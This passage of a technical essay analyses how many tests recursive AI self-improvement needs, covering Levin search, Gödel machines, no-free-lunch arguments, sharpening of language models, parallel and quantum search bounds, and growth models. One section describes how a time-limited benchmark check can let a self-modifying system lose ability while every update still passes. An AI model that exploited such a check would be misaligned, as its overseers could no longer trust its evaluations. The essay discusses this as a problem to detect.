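which gives $E = 8/3$. From $p_4$, the system needs $1/0.58$, or about 1.72, steps to reach $p_2$ and another 4/3 from there.

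Switching programs helps in this example. It shortens a search that starts at $p_3$ from 4 steps to 8/3, and it lets the system reach $p_1$ from $p_4$ even though $p_4$ never proposes $p_1$. But with so few programs, plain testing is faster still. Someone who started at $p_3$ and tried the other three programs in random order would reach $p_1$ after two tests on average.

The advantage appears in larger sets. Wang simulated sets of up to $2^{20}$ programs, about a million. The first program in each set proposed all programs with equal probability, and every other program proposed only between 10 and 100 of them, chosen at random. The average number of steps from the first program to the best one grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the set. Finding the best of a million programs by testing them in random order would take about 524,000 tests on average.

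The scores make this speed possible by measuring each program's distance from the best one. Each program can propose about 55 others on average, and $55^4$ is about 9 million, so a chain of around four proposals connects most programs to the best one. But Wang's method for computing the scores starts by giving the best program a score of 0, which requires knowing which program is best. For a million programs, it then has to process nearly 60 million possible proposals. Wang acknowledges that computing the scores takes longer than trying every program.

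The model therefore shows that self-improvement can be fast when a test that is easy to run reveals how close a program is to the best one, but it gives no reason to think such a test exists. Wang suggests rating programs by their performance on design tasks that can be scored. These ratings would be noisy and might be biased, and he leaves the effects of noise and bias to future work.

### The search for a search

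A self-rewriting AI searches for a good search method as well as a good design. Dembski, in *The Conservation of Information* (2006), asked whether such a "search for a search" is easier than the original search. Dembski and Marks, in *The Search for a Search* (2010), argued that all search techniques work equally well on average. They concluded that a successful search must have had assistance, and that one must ask where it came from.

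Suppose one design in $2^{40}$ works, and treat a search method as a set of odds on which design to test. If the method is chosen blindly, so that the choice favours no design over any other, its average success rate is $2^{-40}$, exactly the same as testing a design blindly. At most one method in 550 billion can then succeed at least half the time, because a larger share would raise the average. Montañez's first bound expresses the same trade-off.

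Dembski worked at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design (ID), the view that an intelligent cause is needed to explain living things. When a related paper he wrote with Marks appeared in an engineering journal, Dembski (2009) announced it on his blog under the heading *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*. The biologist Joe Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, quoted Dembski's claim that "information is not created by unguided evolutionary processes" and questioned what the article had to say about ID.

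The mathematician Olle Häggström (2007), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, had already criticised the assumptions behind Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorems against evolution, and concluded that the argument was irrelevant to evolutionary biology. Dembski and Marks responded, and Häggström replied in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption*, which the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb (2007) announced. Real organisms don't face fitness landscapes drawn at random from all possible ones, because changing one letter of DNA usually leaves an organism about as fit as before.

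The same objection applies to a uniform distribution over search methods. An AI laboratory compares a few training algorithms on small models and keeps the one that works best, rather than picking blindly from all conceivable ones. An algorithm that does well on one model often does well on the next. This search for a search requires tests, but the laboratory can reuse the result many times. Dembski and Marks are right that the advantage must come from somewhere, but ordinary feedback from a structured world can supply it.

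### Optimal up to a constant factor

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that, in one sense, leaves nothing to improve. It works for problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. The method runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. A program that is $l$ bits long gets a share $2^{-l}$ of the running time. If some program of $l$ bits finds and checks a solution in $t$ steps, Levin's method therefore finds one within about

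$$2^{l}\, t$$

steps. The factor $2^l$ stays the same however large the problem becomes, so no program is faster than Levin's method by more than a constant factor.

The constant can be enormous, though. If the best program is 100 bits long, the factor is about $10^{30}$, and most useful programs are much longer. Yampolskiy describes self-improvement by this kind of search as theoretically optimal but infeasible in practice. The constant can also be enormous if we count tests instead of computing steps. Suppose a 20-bit program could search a separable landscape in 41 tests. Levin's method might need 43 million tests to match it, or about 4,900 years at one hour per test. An AI that started with Levin's method and rewrote itself to use the better program would be a million times faster, although both methods count as optimal in the theory. So a proof that a searcher is optimal up to a constant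 factor does not show that it has little room to improve.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Its initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and the goal. A proof searcher works through possible proof techniques, and the machine makes a rewrite once the searcher finds such a proof. The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to look for other rewrites, so the machine can't get stuck at a small improvement when its axioms show that waiting would be better. The machine can also rewrite the proof searcher.

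A Gödel machine is still one searcher, and its proofs can establish only what its axioms and observations already imply. If the axioms allow the needle to be anywhere, the machine may be able to prove that no rewrite would reduce the average below 550 billion tests. If the axioms imply that the landscape is separable, it may be able to find the method that needs 41. A Gödel machine could therefore approach the lower bound for its class of landscapes but not beat it. In AI research, the greater difficulty is finding any proofs at all. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a new mixture of training data will make a large model better at programming, so a Gödel machine would leave the mixture as it is. Recent AI systems that rewrite their own code test their changes instead of proving them useful, and those tests count as queries under the bounds.

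MacFie (2016), in *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms*, describes a related procedure in which theorem provers search for better theorem provers. A prover scores higher the sooner it proves the statements it is likely to face. The current prover looks for a program whose score provably exceeds some threshold, building it one bit at a time by checking whether a suitable program begins with the bits chosen so far. When it succeeds, the new prover takes part in the search for the next. MacFie shows that if any prover has a provable score above some value, the scores of the provers found will eventually reach that value too. But he doesn't estimate how long this takes. A new prover may also be worse than the one before it, and checking each step for a real improvement takes extra work.

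### Self-improvement without outside information

Some people have argued that a machine cut off from the world could not improve itself much because it could not gain information. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without any outside information on how to do it. In the model Mahoney later proposed, as Yampolskiy summarises it, a program $P_1$ outputs a program $P_2$, which outputs $P_3$, and so on, each better than the last at reaching a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity of $P_n$, the length of the shortest program that produces it, grows by at most $O(\log n)$.

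Anyone who has $P_1$ can recreate $P_n$ by running the process and stopping at version $n$. Apart from $P_1$ and a short instruction, they need only the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. The millionth version therefore contains only about 20 bits more information than the first, and the billionth about 30. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a process could gain very little knowledge.

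Other contributors to the same mailing list had already discussed whether complexity is the right measure. Peter de Blanc pointed out that a machine can output a more complex machine, for example by copying itself with a higher model number each time. Some model numbers take more bits to describe than the original machine. McCabe (2008) replied that this was correct but beside the point. A billion personal computers are probably not much more complex than one, since "make a billion copies" is a short instruction, but they can do far more work.

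Yudkowsky made a longer version of this reply in *Complexity and Intelligence*. With enough computing power, a program of a few hundred bits that states the laws of physics could simulate a universe in which a civilisation arises and spends trillions of years on mathematics. By definition the simulation is no more complex than the program, but its inhabitants would be much better at mathematics than we are. A machine could also raise its complexity just by storing random bits, which would teach it nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that some mathematical problems would remain out of reach for any closed system, but considers them so hard that the limit has no practical importance.

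The reply is convincing for abilities that depend on computation. For AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, the rules and training program are short compared with the finished network, which could be recreated by repeating the training with the same random numbers. The reply doesn't help an AI that lacks facts about the world. If the best design for a model depends on what people have written or how a chip behaves, a closed system without that information can't work it out. In a needle search, an AI that rewrites itself a million times without a test knows no more about the needle's position than it did at the start. The extra 20 bits encode only the number of rewrites.

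### Sharpening a language model

Language models that train on their own answers are a practical case of improvement without outside feedback. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start by observing that such models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. A model can easily calculate the probability it gives to a particular answer, but finding its most probable answer can be NP-hard. They use "sharpening" to mean training a model to give the answers it already rates most highly. Sharpening gives the model no new information but makes it much quicker at using what it has.

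In their theory, a query means drawing one answer from the original model and reading off its probability. How many queries the training needs depends mainly on coverage. If the model gives its most probable answer one time in a thousand, someone has to draw about a thousand answers to see it once. Let $C$ be this number averaged over all questions, $\varepsilon$ the share of questions on which the sharpened model may still fail, and $d$ a measure of how many different models are possible. On the hardest class of models, any method that works only from such queries needs at least on the order of

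$$\frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

of them. Halving the permitted failures therefore quadruples the number of samples. For long answers, $C$ can grow exponentially with length, although Huang and colleagues cite evidence that it is often small in practice.

A simple method comes close to this bound. It draws the same number of answers to every question, keeps the most probable one for each, and trains the model on those. It is enough for training to raise the best answer's probability above one half, because the model can then find that answer by choosing the most probable next word, or piece of a word, at every step.

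Two changes to the method avoid the bound. One is to vary the number of answers drawn with the question. If an answer with a probability of one tenth has appeared, a more probable one would almost certainly appear within a hundred samples, so drawing thousands more is pointless. This reduces the dependence on failures from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. The other is to use reinforcement learning that deliberately explores answers the original model would rarely give. The number of samples needed then depends on how the possible models relate to one another instead of on coverage, although in the worst case this may be no better. Like the 3SUM theorem discussed earlier, the bound limits only methods that use the queries it assumes.

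Huang and colleagues also tried a simplified form of sharpening that draws 50 answers and returns the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often gave better results than choosing the most probable next word each time. Training a model on the selected answers also helped in the cases they tested.

This form of self-improvement soon stops helping, however. Once the model nearly always gives the answer it originally rated most probable, a second round would select the same answer. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more consistently wrong. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a similar limit in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, nearly three quarters of them from 2026. Systems improved most when they had a formal way to check their results, such as a proof checker, and least when they had only their own judgement. Almost all the newer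 systems for revising a model's own answers used some external signal, such as the result of running code.

### Why no automatic check is perfect

An AI that rewrites itself needs a way to check whether each new version is better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic check can always finish and accept exactly the true improvements. Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. Someone who has the check's code can write a new program that runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check is wrong either way. Random choices in the check don't remove the problem. But the theorem doesn't limit the speed of self-improvement, because it puts no bound on how many tests or how much time an improvement takes. A check may reject many good programs and still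 accept enough others for rapid progress. A Gödel machine, for example, never accepts a false improvement if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many true ones. Moser and colleagues say that their results do not rule out self-improvement.

Moser and colleagues also show that a perfect check is possible if the list of candidates is finite and each is judged by what it does within a time limit. The self-referring program then fails because it can't finish running the check before its time is up. But a time limit can hide a loss of ability. Suppose a program solves 100 tasks correctly but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task but causes it to fail on another. After 50 updates, its benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. Every update passes the check.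 They recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss but make testing take longer.

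## What parallel copies, randomness and quantum computers change

A laboratory can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its hardware allows, and the copies can run many tests at once. A round is a batch of tests sent out before any of their answers come back. With enough hardware, how long a search takes depends on the number of rounds, so the value of a million copies depends on how many tests have to wait for earlier answers.

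If a million parallel copies each take a different share of the 1.1 trillion designs in a needle search, they still need about 550 billion tests on average, but only 550,000 rounds. At one hour per round, the search takes 63 years instead of 63 million. Doerr notes that for some problems of this kind a searcher gains nothing by adapting to earlier answers, though for most problems it gains a great deal.

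A single dial with 1.1 trillion settings is the opposite case. The halving method described earlier finds a local optimum with about 80 tests, but they take 40 rounds because each pair of tests depends on the previous pair's result. Two million copies could instead test about a million evenly spaced settings, then test every setting between the two tested settings on either side of the best one. This takes two rounds and 3.1 million tests, which is one-twentieth as many rounds but about 39,000 times as many tests.

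Some structured searches do divide well among parallel copies. On a separable landscape with 40 choices, the searcher can test a starting design and all 40 single changes in one round, then combine the changes that helped. If no interaction involves more than three choices, one round of 10,701 tests reveals the whole landscape. Copies can also run repeated tests in parallel to average out noise. In all these cases the searcher can list its tests in advance, which it can't do when following an unknown path.

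### Finding a local optimum in a few rounds

Brânzei and colleagues worked out how the number of tests depends on the number of rounds. In neural-network tuning, one of their applications, a round means training many configurations at once. Suppose there are $N$ designs and a chain of small changes leads from any design to any other. Finding a local optimum in $t$ rounds then takes at least on the order of

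$$t\,N^{1/t} - t$$

tests on the hardest landscape.

Their proof links all the designs in a rooted tree and picks a target at random. Scores rise along the path from the root to the target and fall with distance from the root everywhere else, so the target is the only local optimum. The searcher knows the tree, so a test reveals only whether the tested design lies on the path. A batch of $q$ tests can therefore split the remaining candidates into at most $q+1$ groups. Getting from $N$ candidates to one in $t$ rounds takes the fewest tests when each round splits them into about $N^{1/t}$ groups, which requires $N^{1/t}-1$ tests per round.

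With 1.1 trillion designs, the formula gives 2.1 million tests for 2 rounds and 109 for 12. If each round lasts a week, a developer who can wait twelve weeks instead of two might need about 19,000 times fewer tests. Both test counts assume the search must always succeed, and they fall by about a tenth if it may fail one time in ten.

Whether a real method can come close to these minimums depends on how the designs are connected. Brânzei and colleagues' method uses separators, which are sets of designs whose removal breaks the space into unconnected pieces. The searcher tests a whole separator in the first round. A climb that starts from the best design in the separator cannot cross it, so the searcher can ignore every piece that does not touch that design. If $s$ designs are enough to separate any part of the space and no design has more than $\Delta$ neighbours, the method needs at most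 $4t\,N^{1/t}(s\Delta)^{1-1/t}$ tests. For the single dial, that is about 12 million tests in 2 rounds and 910 in 12.

For 40 yes-or-no choices, separators don't help, because any set that splits the space evenly contains a large share of all the designs. The figure of 109 tests is also far too low there, since Zhang's bound implies that the hardest landscapes take on the order of 6.6 million tests, even with unlimited rounds.

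For such spaces, Brânzei and colleagues propose a parallel form of hill climbing. The copies first test random designs, then test every design near the best one to plan several moves ahead. With 40 choices, 760,098 other designs are within five changes of the current one, so a million copies can test them all in one round and work out the next five moves. Planning a sixth move would take another 3.8 million tests.

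We can use this to estimate how quickly a million copies search the hardest landscapes. After 469 rounds of random testing, about 2,300 designs on average score higher than the best one found. Climbing from that design takes at most that many moves, or another 469 rounds at five moves per round. The whole search therefore takes at most about 940 rounds on average, while one searcher using Aldous's method may need 13 million successive tests. By this comparison, a million copies are about 14,000 times faster.

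### Following gradients in parallel

The number of dimensions matters in a similar way when designs are continuous. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the search for a design where the slope is at most $\varepsilon$, a modest goal because every peak and valley bottom qualifies. It proves that for smooth landscapes with many dimensions, the search takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds in the worst case, even if the number of tests per round grows as any fixed power of the number of dimensions. Gradient descent matches this with one test per round.

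If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. The theorem applies once there are roughly 100 million dials, fewer than the number of weights in a large language model. The hard landscapes divide the dials into random groups that form a chain, and the searcher has to find each group before it can learn anything about the next from the slope. Even an enormous batch of guesses would almost certainly miss a later group.

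With few dials, a few rounds are enough. For three dials and the same $\varepsilon$, a plain grid search takes about a million tests in one round. If the number of rounds can grow as the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, about 100 tests per round are enough, again ignoring constants. Zhou and colleagues give a method that needs close to that many tests per round with a fixed number of rounds.

Parallel tests help little even on convex landscapes. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) proved that with $n$ dials, large batches of tests bring no worthwhile gain in the worst case for about the first $n^{1/3}$ rounds. Nemirovski, who first studied the question in 1994, had already used a similar construction for a different measure of distance. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) extended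 the range to about $\sqrt n$ rounds. For a billion dials, these limits are about 1,000 and 32,000 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In Nemirovski's construction, the loss at any point is the height of the highest of many tilted planes. Each plane tilts in a random direction unknown to the searcher, and later planes sit slightly lower, so the earlier ones cover them. With a billion dials, nearly every guess is almost perpendicular to a hidden direction and reveals nothing about it, so each round uncovers only one new direction, however many guesses the copies make.

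Beyond about $\sqrt n$ rounds, running tests in parallel does reduce the number of rounds needed, but it can require far more tests in total. Suppose there are a billion dials and $LR$, the slope limit times the distance to the best design, is 1,000 times the tolerance. Gradient descent then takes about a million rounds. The parallel method of Bubeck and colleagues takes about 100,000 rounds, but uses around $10^{20}$ tests in total, or $10^{15}$ per round.

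Other problems allow much larger savings. Suppose a developer must choose a limited number of training data sources, and each extra source adds less the more sources the model already has. For problems with such diminishing returns, Balkanski and Singer describe methods that cut the number of rounds from order $n$ to order $\log n$ and guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible score. With 1,000 sources, that could mean about 10 rounds instead of 1,000.

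Copies can also split the work of a single test, which *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) distinguishes from testing many points at once. A model's loss is an average over its training examples, so a thousand chips can each compute part of the same gradient. Each step then takes less time, but in the worst case the number of steps stays the same.

### What randomness adds

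Exact copies that make no random choices would all run the same test, so they need either an agreed division of the work or some randomness. Random sampling requires no coordination, which is why Brânzei and colleagues let their copies draw designs independently. But the copies sometimes repeat one another's tests, which in a needle search doubles the average total from 550 billion tests to 1.1 trillion.

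Randomness also protects a single searcher from landscapes that defeat its method. Suppose half of the 1.1 trillion designs are good. If the searcher tests them in a fixed order, in the worst landscape all the good ones come last, and it fails 550 billion times before its first success. A searcher that picks at random needs about two tests on average, whatever the arrangement. For a needle function, the gain is only a factor of two. Doerr calls the question of which problems benefit from randomness widely open.

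Randomness has this advantage partly because searchers are judged by their worst case, but nobody arranges the landscape of AI designs to defeat a particular searcher. If the landscape is drawn from a known probability distribution, some searcher that makes no random choices does at least as well on average as any that does. The lower bounds on rounds given above already apply to searchers that make random choices.

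### Quantum search

A quantum computer can involve all the designs in a single query. Each design has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of seeing that design when someone measures the computer. In Grover's algorithm for needle search, each of the $N$ designs starts with an amplitude of $1/\sqrt N$. Each query, followed by a fixed operation, raises the needle's amplitude by about $2/\sqrt N$ at first. After about $0.8\sqrt N$ queries, a measurement will almost certainly show the needle. For 1.1 trillion designs, that is about 820,000 queries instead of 550 billion.

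A quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of $\sqrt N$ queries to reliably find one needle among $N$ designs, as Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) recall in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved this in the 1990s. Suppose the algorithm makes $T$ queries to a landscape with no needle. The squared amplitudes in each query add up to 1, so some design receives a total of at most $T/N$ over the whole run. Placing a needle at that design changes the algorithm's final state by at most about $2T/\sqrt N$, so the algorithm can't reliably detect the needle unless $T$ is of order $\sqrt N$.

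Quantum search also benefits less from copies. If a million quantum computers each search a separate set of 1.1 million designs, they need about 820 rounds. That is a thousand times faster than one quantum computer searching all the designs, whereas a million ordinary copies make an ordinary needle search a million times faster. A quantum computer would also have to run the test on all its designs at once. For AI design, that means training and evaluating neural networks inside the quantum computation, which is far beyond any existing machine.

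### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Some quantum algorithms reduce the number of queries by far more than a square root. The best-known example is Peter Shor's factoring algorithm, which depends on finding a repeating pattern. *The need for structure in quantum speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) proves that if shuffling a problem's inputs and outputs leaves it unchanged, a quantum computer needs at least the ninth root of the number of queries that an ordinary randomised searcher needs. This condition resembles the one under which the no-free-lunch theorems hold. For these problems, the bound rules out an exponential advantage but still allows a very large one, since the ninth root of 550 billion is only about 20.

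They also stated a conjecture about yes-or-no questions on random strings of bits, which Turturean (2026) proved in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. Instances of a non-public Anthropic model found the proof, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

After $T$ queries, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the bits of the string. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this probability when the bit flips. Turturean proved that a polynomial of degree $d$ with values between 0 and 1 and variance $v$ has a bit with influence at least $(v/d)^7$, however long the string is. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining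 polynomial is nearly constant.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from Physical Superintelligence, the startup where Turturean did the work, gives a small example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

Bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, and no other bit has more than 0.02. After reading only bit 4, an ordinary computer can place the probability either between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9.

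So for most random strings, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer queries than an ordinary one. Turturean shows that an ordinary computer can approximate a $T$-query quantum algorithm within $\varepsilon$, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of strings, using at most $(4T)^8\varepsilon^{-14}\delta^{-8}$ queries. With 10 quantum queries and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that bound is about $7\times10^{34}$, so the theorem does not show that the quantum advantage is small for problems of practical size.

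In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the result excludes only speedups that most researchers had not expected to exist. The result doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of physics and chemistry, and it doesn't extend to search problems. Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one, even though its oracle is random. Looking for a better AI design is also a search problem, so the theorem doesn't settle how much quantum computers could help with it, although the earlier square-root bound does for needle functions.

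### A population of AI researchers

Suppose each training run takes a week and a million copies can each do one at once. The table compares them with a single researcher who runs one test after another, for designs with 40 yes-or-no choices. All the times assume exact scores, and those for a needle and a local optimum are averages.

| Landscape | One test at a time | A million tests per round |
|---|---|---|
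| Needle | 10.5 billion years | 10,500 years |
| Hardest landscape, local optimum | At most 250,000 years | At most 18 years |
| One peak and 1,000 possible scores | At most 770 years | At most 4 years |
| Interactions among at most three choices | 205 years | 2 weeks |
| Separable | 41 weeks | 2 weeks |

A large population of copies helps most when researchers can plan many useful experiments in advance, and much less when each improvement depends on the one before. Forty copies can test every one-step change to the current design and make one move a week, or 52 a year. A population large enough to look five moves ahead can make 260 a year, but it runs 19,000 times as many tests each week.

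The comparison also assumes enough hardware for a million simultaneous training runs, which copying the researchers doesn't provide. With fixed hardware, running more tests at once leaves less for each. Running them one after another, each on all the chips, lets a laboratory use each result to choose the next test. But adding chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because each gradient step starts from the result of the previous one, so some parallel testing makes sense even with fixed hardware.

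More copies can also use the waiting time to analyse earlier results and plan what to do after each possible outcome. This may improve the next batch, but the results don't arrive sooner. In mathematics, a population of AI researchers can get answers much faster. In Turturean's project, instances of the model proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another, and PSI reports a complete proof during the third day. If each test had been a week-long training run, the first results would not have come back by then.

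## Models that turn search difficulty into a speed of improvement

A lower bound gives the minimum number of tests a search needs, but not how fast an AI could improve itself. To predict that speed, a model must also specify how long each test takes, how much each success improves the AI, and whether a better AI searches faster. Models that differ on these points can predict completely different speeds of self-improvement, even if they assume the same search difficulty.

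### Naam's N² argument

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that self-improvement would soon fade because the difficulty of most real problems grows much faster than their size. In chemistry, for example, even the fastest approximate simulations take time proportional to $N^2$, where $N$ is the size of the problem. The first version of the essay supposed that designing intelligence is also an $N^2$ problem. Under that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

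The 70 per cent figure comes from wrongly dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead of multiplying ($1/\sqrt2$ is about 0.71). An AI with twice the ability does twice the work, and if difficulty grows as the square, twice the work reaches $\sqrt2$ times as far. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, pointed out that the original figure made no sense, because the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor. In the updated essay, the AI designs a successor 40 per cent more intelligent, the next gain is 19 per cent, and all the gains together amount to a doubling.

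To reproduce these numbers, let the team have ability 1 and its AI ability 2, and let a design of ability $x$ take $x^2$ units of work. The team did 4 units of work to design the AI. In the same time the AI does 8, enough for a design of ability $\sqrt8$, or 2.83. That successor does 11.3 units and reaches 3.36. The sequence approaches 4, because a designer of ability 4 does 16 units of work, just enough to design another of ability 4. A reader, Paul Baumbart, defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and plotted the same model for other ways difficulty could rise with intelligence. The plots showed runaway growth only when difficulty rose linearly or very nearly so.

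The ceiling at 4 exists only because each generation starts from nothing. If the AI instead keeps the 4 units of work already done and adds its own 8, it has 12 units and reaches an ability of 3.46. The next generation reaches 5.09, which is above the ceiling, and the one after that reaches 6.80. Ability eventually rises by about 2 per generation, so it grows without limit, but by a shrinking percentage. This version better fits a search by testing, because a searcher keeps its record of past answers. Naam was right that an $N^2$ problem produces no explosion in this model, but wrong that progress would converge to a limit.

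### Which of Gwern's replies apply to tests

Gwern's replies concern running time, and only some of them also apply when we count tests.

Hardness proofs usually describe the worst case, and typical cases may be easy. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, yet people have found the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 cities. Most query bounds also describe the worst case, so typical cases may be easy there too. Needle functions are an exception, because they are as hard on average as in the worst case if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere.

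An approximate answer may also be good enough. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities, Gwern cites a solution within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Approximation likewise helps an AI developer when good designs are common or lie near other good ones, but a needle function has no second-best design worth finding. Gwern also suggests changing the problem, as warehouse owners do when they mark the floor so that robots can always determine their position. An AI laboratory can similarly build tests that return more information, which can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs.

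Complexity theory ignores constant factors, but specialised hardware or better code can make a program run many times faster. These gains shorten each test without reducing the number of tests. Gwern adds that an AI could acquire more computers, whereas Naam's argument assumes fixed resources. With a million times the computing power, a method that takes $N^2$ steps can handle a problem a thousand times larger, but a needle search can cover only 20 more yes-or-no choices. If a test depends on earlier results, extra computers also can't run it until those results are available.

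Two of the replies don't apply to query bounds at all. Query bounds don't need unproved assumptions, so they avoid the reply that the assumptions behind hardness results could be false. They also usually allow for random choices already, which answers the reply that randomized algorithms may be faster.

Gwern also argues that small advantages compound. The chess program Komodo should score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, judging by their ratings. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Likewise, each extra neuron may help an animal less than the one before, yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet. The argument is a good reason to care about modest gains in ability, however we measure the difficulty of finding them. But it concerns what an AI can do with an advantage,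 and an advantage speeds up self-improvement only if it makes the next improvement easier to find.

Gwern also notes that neither Good nor the writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required growth to continue for ever. Even in Naam's corrected model, the AI ends up with four times the ability of the entire team that built the first one.

*10 quick takes about AGI* likewise dismisses complexity theory as a practical limit on AI. In the comments, one reader suggested that intelligence eventually comes down to trying things, as evolution does. Another replied that machine learning already lets drug and materials researchers run many fewer experiments, and asked how low that number would have to get. To answer that, we need to know how many tests each improvement takes.

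### How often a random test sets a record

Suppose that the scores of new designs are independent random draws, so that no result is a clue to any other. As noted earlier, test number $n$ then sets a record with probability $1/n$, because each of the $n$ designs tested is equally likely to be the best so far. Counting the first test as a record, the average number of records in $n$ tests is

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n \approx \ln n + 0.58.$$

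That is about 14 improvements for a million tests and 28 for a trillion, whatever the distribution of scores.

The same reasoning applies to the wait for the next improvement. If a laboratory has run $n$ tests, the chance that it sets no new record by test $m$ is $n/m$, because the best of the first $m$ designs is equally likely to be any of them. To have an even chance of another improvement, the laboratory must therefore double its total number of tests. A laboratory that runs a million tests a year can expect 14 records in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third.

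To keep finding records at a steady rate, the laboratory must increase its total number of tests exponentially. On average it finds one more record each time the total grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.72. An AI that searched this way could therefore speed up its own progress only if a typical improvement made its testing more than 2.72 times as fast.

### How large the improvements are

The size of the improvements depends on how common exceptionally good designs are. Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that a random design scores above $x$, and let $Z_K$ be the best score among $K$ designs. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved that as $K$ grows, the distribution of $K\bar F(Z_K)$ approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1. This follows because the chance that all $K$ designs miss the top $m/K$ of the distribution is $(1-m/K)^K$, which approaches $e^{-m}$. The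 best of $K$ designs therefore usually scores near the level that one design in $K$ exceeds.

The table gives that level for four distributions. In the Pareto example, the chance of scoring above $x$ is $1/x^2$.

| Distribution of scores | Best of a million | Best of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exponential with an average of 1 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the average | 4.8 | 7.0 |
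| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999999 |

Every row has the same number of records, but the records improve quality by very different amounts. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum used this kind of search to explain economic growth. If the chance of scoring above $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$, the best of $K$ tested designs scores around $K^{1/\alpha}$, so quality grows at $1/\alpha$ times the growth rate of $K$. With the thinner exponential tail, each doubling of $K$ adds only a fixed amount to quality, so quality rises linearly even when $K$ grows exponentially.

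Jones was uncomfortable assuming a Pareto distribution, and proposed that new ideas are combinations of old ones. With $N$ ingredients there are $2^N$ possible recipes, though most of them may be bad. If $N$ grows exponentially and researchers evaluate every recipe, the number of draws grows so fast that even a thin-tailed distribution produces exponential growth in quality.

The two models also predict different numbers of valuable ideas. In Kortum's model, the number of tests grows exponentially and valuable ideas arrive at a constant rate, as the record rule implies. In Jones's model, improvements are smaller but arrive more and more often. Jones found that patents and academic publications had risen substantially over time, which supports his model, although many patents and papers may not be improvements as the model defines them.

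The combinatorial model doesn't explain how researchers could test so many recipes. Going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds 1.1 trillion recipes. If their qualities are independent, testing one recipe reveals nothing about the others, so researchers have to test each one. Jones assumes that they can process new ingredients fast enough. They could if a few tests revealed the quality of many recipes, but that would require regularities that independent draws rule out.

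### Improving a design with interacting parts

Engineers usually change part of an existing design instead of choosing a new one at random. James McNerney and colleagues modelled this kind of progress in 2011, and a simplified version of their model shows how interactions between parts slow it down. Suppose changing any part means redesigning $d$ parts together. Each redesigned part gets a random new cost between 0 and 1, and the engineer keeps the change if the total cost falls.

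If every part currently costs $c$, and $c$ is small, the chance of success is

$$\frac{(dc)^d}{d!}.$$

At $c = 0.1$, one attempt in 10 succeeds if parts are independent and one in 222 if they interact in threes. Once costs have halved, the odds fall to one in 20 and about one in 1,800. Each further halving of cost therefore takes about $2^d$ times as many attempts as the last, so to halve the cost the engineer has to double the total number of attempts if parts are independent and increase it eightfold if $d = 3$.

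An AI laboratory that could redesign its optimiser without changing anything else would thus have much better prospects than one that had to retune the whole training recipe after every change. But the calculation assumes that redesigns are chosen blindly, and a searcher that understood how the parts interact could do better.

### Luuk's simulated searchers

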